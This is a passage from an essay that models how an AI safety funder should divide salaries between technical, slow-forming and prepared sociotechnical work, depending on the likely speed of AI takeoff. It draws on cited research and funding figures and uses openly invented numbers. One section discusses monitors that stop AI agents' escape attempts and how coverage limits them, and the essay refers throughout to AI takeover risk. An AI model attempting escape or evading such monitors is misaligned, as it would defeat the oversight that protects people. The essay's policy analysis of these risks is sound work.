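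Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that early technical work would be very valuable even if everyone were certain of a slow takeoff. Research takes calendar time as well as labour, and if it takes a year longer than takeoff, it will finish too late however slow takeoff is. Everyone with a supercomputer would then have to understand and apply the results. That could also be slow, since scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Someone objected that AI researchers had come to agree that biased algorithms were a problem in about five years. Byrnes answered that they agreed on the problem but had nothing like the settled rules that engineers follow to build bridges.

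Byrnes's point matters for the argument from speed because it means that technical safety work also takes time to have an effect. If a new alignment method takes four years to go from idea to standard practice, a six-month takeoff is too short for it as well.

Another critic doubted that a slow takeoff would make the danger more obvious. Customers complain about faults they can see, so companies train those away and may be left with faults that nobody sees. Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic paid for monitoring on a scale they had not previously thought necessary, as one would expect from Shlegeris's account. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment.

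### Resilience as a policy for gradual change

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject both fast takeoff scenarios and weighing possible futures by their probability. They argue that insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

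Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. This means taking steps in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and relying less on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They sort the measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
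| Building capacity | Technical expertise in government, transparency rules, research on risks | Still helps |
| Direct protection | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Still helps |
| Spreading AI and its regulation widely | Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make the AI harder to control |

They hope that people who disagree about everything else can support the first three groups. They would pursue the fourth cautiously and be ready to change course.

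Being ready to change course is a good safeguard for a policy that a government can reverse, such as having several regulators. It protects people much less after a company has released a powerful open model, because nobody can recall the copies. The first three groups also don't help equally in every future. A country might take a decade to rebuild its local newspapers but could set up an incident hotline in months, so a director who can fund ten salaries still has to rank the groups.

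Narayanan and Kapoor also raise an objection that no estimate of takeoff speed would resolve. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think this is why some scholars opposed California's SB 1047. Requiring a licence to develop AI restricts people's freedom, while funding better defences does not, so the licence needs a stronger justification even if it would prevent the same amount of harm.

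### Working on the futures where effort counts most

Some people prefer to prepare for the future in which their work would make the most difference, even if it isn't the most likely one. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, examines this idea. The note is about how soon AI will automate AI research, but it predicts that a later takeoff would also be slower, so much of its reasoning applies to takeoff speed.

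The note compares automation in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and estimates how well things would go in each case if people avoided an AI takeover. The 2035 future is worth about 1.3 times as much as the 2027 one in one set of guesses, and about 1.5 times as much in the other. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case, before considering how likely each case is.

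The note suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well be able to plan for an early takeoff, because a later one would give governments and other funders time to do more of the work. Funders probably can't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, so they should plan for a takeoff closer to 2035.

The two sets of guesses are much closer on the ratio than on anything else. One gives the 2027 future about a 21% chance of turning out close to the best possible, and the other about 4.4%. The ratio is therefore a weak basis for reallocating money. One part of the reasoning is more useful than the numbers. The danger that a few people seize extreme power lowers the value of the 2027 future more than anything else does, and AI that reliably obeyed those people would not prevent it. Even a director who planned only for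 a fast takeoff would therefore have reason to hire someone to work on who controls AI companies.

### A simple model with invented numbers

Let p be the probability that takeoff is fast, meaning that it ends before institutions can complete a round of adjustment. Suppose the number of points of protection that one salary buys depends on takeoff speed. The numbers below are invented.

Technical work is worth 5 points if takeoff is fast and 6 if it is slow. It gains a little from a slow takeoff because researchers can test their ideas on weaker systems, but not much, because companies would then do more of the work themselves. Slow-forming sociotechnical work, such as developing liability law or professional norms, is worth 2 if takeoff is fast, because most of it arrives too late, and 10 if it is slow. The expected values are:

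Technical: 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p

Slow-forming sociotechnical: 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p

These are equal when p is 4/7, or about 0.57. The director should hire for sociotechnical work if p is lower and for technical work if p is higher. In general, the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is the advantage of sociotechnical work in a slow takeoff (here 4) and b is the advantage of technical work in a fast one (here 3). If technical work were worth 8 in a fast takeoff, b would be 6 and the threshold would fall to 0.4.

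So far the argument from speed looks right, because sociotechnical work is the better choice only if a slow takeoff is likely enough. But some sociotechnical measures, such as emergency powers that officials draft in advance, can take effect in days or weeks. If a salary spent on prepared measures is worth 6 points in a fast takeoff and 7 in a slow one, its average value is 7 − p, where p is the probability of a fast takeoff.

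| Expected points per salary | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Slow-forming sociotechnical | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Prepared sociotechnical | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Prepared measures now score one point higher than technical work at every p. This is not evidence about the real world, because the example gives them one more point in each case. Someone who thinks a new monitoring method would protect people better than a drafted bill can reverse the numbers.

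Slow-forming and prepared measures are equally valuable at p = 3/7, or about 0.43. Both are sociotechnical, so the director is choosing between two lawyers rather than between an engineer and a lawyer. One would help shape negligence law over ten years, and the other would finish an emergency bill by the spring. People who expect a fast takeoff may be right to distrust the first project, but they may be wrong to conclude anything about the second from that.

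This also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. If one option is better in both futures, the director can choose it without knowing p. She needs a probability only when the best option differs between futures, and then she can't avoid one, because hiring either lawyer implies a judgment about p.

Some measures might do harm in one of the futures. Suppose promoting open models is worth 11 points in a slow takeoff and −5 in a fast one. It would then be the best choice only if p, the probability of a fast takeoff, were below 1/8. A director who thought a fast takeoff very unlikely, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could reasonably support it, but one who put the probability at 1/5 should not.

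### Why a mixture is usually better

In the model so far, the director does best by spending everything on one kind of work. But real projects have diminishing returns, since the tenth lawyer drafting the same bill adds less than the first. Suppose x salaries spent on one kind of work are worth √x times as much as a single salary, so four people achieve twice as much as one. The best division then gives each kind of work a share proportional to the square of the expected value of a single salary spent on it.

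| Salaries out of ten | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Slow-forming sociotechnical | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Prepared sociotechnical | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

A mixture also limits the loss from a bad forecast. Suppose the director divides her salaries on the assumption that p is 0.4, when better forecasters would have told her 0.8. With the best mixture for 0.4, she still gets about 97% of what she could have achieved with the better forecast. If returns did not diminish, the best choice for 0.4 would be to put everything into slow-forming work, and she would get only 58%.

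Very small teams often have increasing returns, because two inspectors can't inspect much. Diminishing returns also depend on total spending on a kind of work, not on one foundation's spending. A small foundation may therefore do best by putting all ten salaries into whatever the rest of the field neglects.

### Safeguards that nobody has to use

The model also treats each kind of work as separate, but a technical safeguard protects people only if companies use it. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of escape attempts by the AI agents it covers, and the companies that use it run 30% of the most capable agents. If attempts are spread evenly across those most capable agents, the monitor stops 27% of them. Improving it to stop 95% of the attempts it covers would raise this to 28.5%, while a rule that doubled its use would raise it to 54%.

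Engineers can also add more than the rule does. If the monitor caught only 20% of attempts, the same rule would raise the total from 6% to 12%, while engineers who raised the monitor's catch rate to 90% would bring the total to 27%. The next salary should usually fund work on whichever factor is weaker.

In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger called for much more technical work that supports governance. He also thought that AI ethics researchers had relevant expertise that the safety community barely understood. Measuring the speed of AI research is a good example of technical work that supports governance, because a law triggered by that speed and a way to measure it are each of little use alone.

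In a fast takeoff, a legislature would have no time to require a monitor that engineers had just invented. A company might adopt it voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it accepted a large computing bill for monitoring, but might not if it were in a close race. The 5 points for technical work in a fast takeoff therefore depend on somebody using the results, and should be lower if nobody has prepared a general requirement to adopt the best available safeguards.

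### Slow work has to start first

The speed of a takeoff and its starting date are separate uncertainties, but the model combines them by giving slow-forming work a single value of 2 in a fast takeoff. If legislators proposed a rule now and it took as long as the EU's high-risk duties, it would come too late for a six-month takeoff in 2028 but in time for one in 2036.

Suppose instead that slow-forming work is worth 1 if a fast takeoff begins within a few years and 8 if it begins later. The figure of 2 for a fast takeoff then implies a one-in-seven chance that it would begin late. If the chance is even, the figure rises to 4.5. Slow-forming work is then worth more than technical work whenever the probability of a fast takeoff is below 0.89, up from 0.57, and more than prepared measures whenever it is below 0.67, up from 0.43. A director could therefore be fairly sure that takeoff will be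 fast and still have good reason to fund work on liability law. Recent forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are evidence against a late start, though some well-informed people still expect full automation to take until about 2040.

Krueger used climate change to show how long the slow work can take. He said that scientists had agreed about the problem for roughly 40 years, yet progress was still poor. AI researchers lacked such a consensus, so he considered them very far behind schedule. The comparison may be too gloomy, since much of the delay over climate came from the expense of giving up fossil fuels and many AI rules are cheaper, but it does show that starting early is not enough.

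Funders have good reason to save some money for research that AI will soon do cheaply. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that once AI can do a job, a funder could employ as many AI workers as it could pay for, without having to find and train them. But this is a poor reason to postpone work that depends on public agreement. Forethought argues that people can't always leave such work to later AI systems, partly because some opportunities close before those systems exist.

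### Can anyone do much about a fast takeoff?

The values for a fast takeoff assume that work done beforehand would help. If nothing anyone did could affect the outcome, all those values would be zero, and the director should plan for a slow takeoff no matter how unlikely she thought it was. To include this, multiply every value for a fast takeoff by a factor f. The line between slow-forming and technical work then becomes:

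p = 4/(4 + 3f)

| Factor f | What it means | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effort makes no difference in a fast takeoff | 1 |
| 0.5 | Effort achieves half as much as the example assumes | 0.73 |
| 1 | The original example | 0.57 |
| 2 | Effort achieves twice as much | 0.4 |

Two people who agree about p could still divide their money differently because they disagree about f. Pessimists about fast takeoff and believers in sociotechnical work can also fund the same projects for opposite reasons.

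A factor above 1 is plausible if few other people have prepared for a fast takeoff, because the first plan is usually worth more than the fifth. A factor near zero is plausible for a takeoff of a few days. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both halted risky work at short notice, which suggests that people could do something during a takeoff that lasts several months. But the two companies could still stop their models, and that might not be true of the models that matter most.

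### Where the people and the money are now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same researcher's 2022 count was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Non-technical work grew from a quarter of the total to about 45%.

These figures are rough. The researcher made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Readers found an organisation listed twice and thought the number for Google DeepMind was too low. One noticed that each new count had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true figures might be 50% to 100% higher than the latest count. That would put the 2025 total between about 1,650 and 2,200.

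The "non-technical" count also doesn't match sociotechnical work. It includes forecasters and leaves out most of the lawyers, standards engineers and company compliance staff whose work makes rules effective. It doesn't separate slow-forming work from prepared measures, which is the division that matters most in the model.

The number of people working on safety inside the companies may be small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, fewer than the other count. The two estimates probably use different definitions of safety work.

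*A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $764 million in individual grants that its compiler could document between 2005 and June 2026. About $326 million (43%) went to "field-building", which covers fellowships, regranting funds and some large government programmes, and can't be assigned to either technical or sociotechnical work. For 2023, the dataset lists $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance. Governments overtook private donors as a source of funding around that time.

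The dataset shows only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but it leaves out companies' spending on their own interpretability teams and investments in start-ups. It also leaves out non-public grants, and *AI safety funder bulletin* could not establish how much Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest private funder in the field, gave to AI safety through them.

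Political spending is another omission. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the American midterm elections by 6 November. Safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, more than twice the governance grants recorded for 2023, and technology investors and executives who oppose strict regulation spent the other $27.9 million. How much of the $44.4 million counts as safety work is debatable.

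In the square-root version of the model, technical work should get at most about 38% of the effort for any value of p, yet it had about 55% of the staff in the 2025 count. By that measure, the next salary should go to sociotechnical work. But someone who thinks p is 0.5 could defend the existing division by arguing that technical work is worth about 1.8 times as much as the invented numbers imply, which is not an extreme view.

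AI safety may soon receive much more money. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, more than all the grants in the genealogy's dataset from January 2024 to June 2026 combined.

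One drawback, Stan points out, is that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth, because Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted had asked Claude, which answered 10%, but that person would have guessed higher.

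A crash in AI shares could cut safety funding just when standards bodies and legal researchers had time to use it. The crash would probably follow disappointing progress in AI, which would itself be a sign of a slow takeoff, and work that takes a long time to develop is worth the most in a slow takeoff. One suggestion is that the lost funding might not matter, because money would be worth much less in that world, but this may be true only for some technical work. Funders can reduce the risk by paying for slow projects several years in advance, while AI shares are still valuable.

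### What should change the division

Learning the speed of takeoff would be valuable. At p = 0.5, the best single kind of work is worth 6.5 points per salary. If the director knew the speed in advance, she would choose prepared measures in a fast takeoff (6 points) and slow-forming work in a slow one (10 points), for an average of 8. She should therefore be willing to spend as much as 19% of her budget on a perfect forecast, provided that it came before the slow work had to start. Real forecasts are much worse than perfect, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, so both sides could fund this work.

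New evidence should change p according to how much more likely it is in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose the director starts at p = 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, and learns something twice as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. The odds become 4 to 3, and p becomes 0.57. The table applies this to four things she might learn. The likelihoods are again invented, and the salaries come from the square-root version of the model.

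| Evidence | Likelihood if fast, compared with slow | New p | Slow-forming | Prepared | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, without extra research chips | 4 times | 0.73 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| METR finds progress at three times the old pace instead of two | 2 times | 0.57 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| AI improves at tasks that people can specify, but not at choosing research questions | Half | 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
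| Progress returns to its old pace when companies stop adding research chips | A third | 0.18 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even the strongest of these would move fewer than two of the ten salaries. People can therefore disagree strongly about takeoff speed and still choose similar budgets, at least if they accept diminishing returns and have prepared measures to fund. Without prepared measures, the same evidence would matter more, because only technical work would help in a fast takeoff.

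Evidence about institutions should also affect the split. If governments showed that they could regularly write and enforce good rules within a year, slow-forming work might be worth 5 points in a fast takeoff instead of 2. At p = 0.4, its share would rise from 3.8 salaries to 4.6, about the same increase as if the director learned that AI was struggling to choose research questions. The director therefore has as much reason to track how long California takes to turn its November announcement into binding safety standards as to track the next benchmark score.
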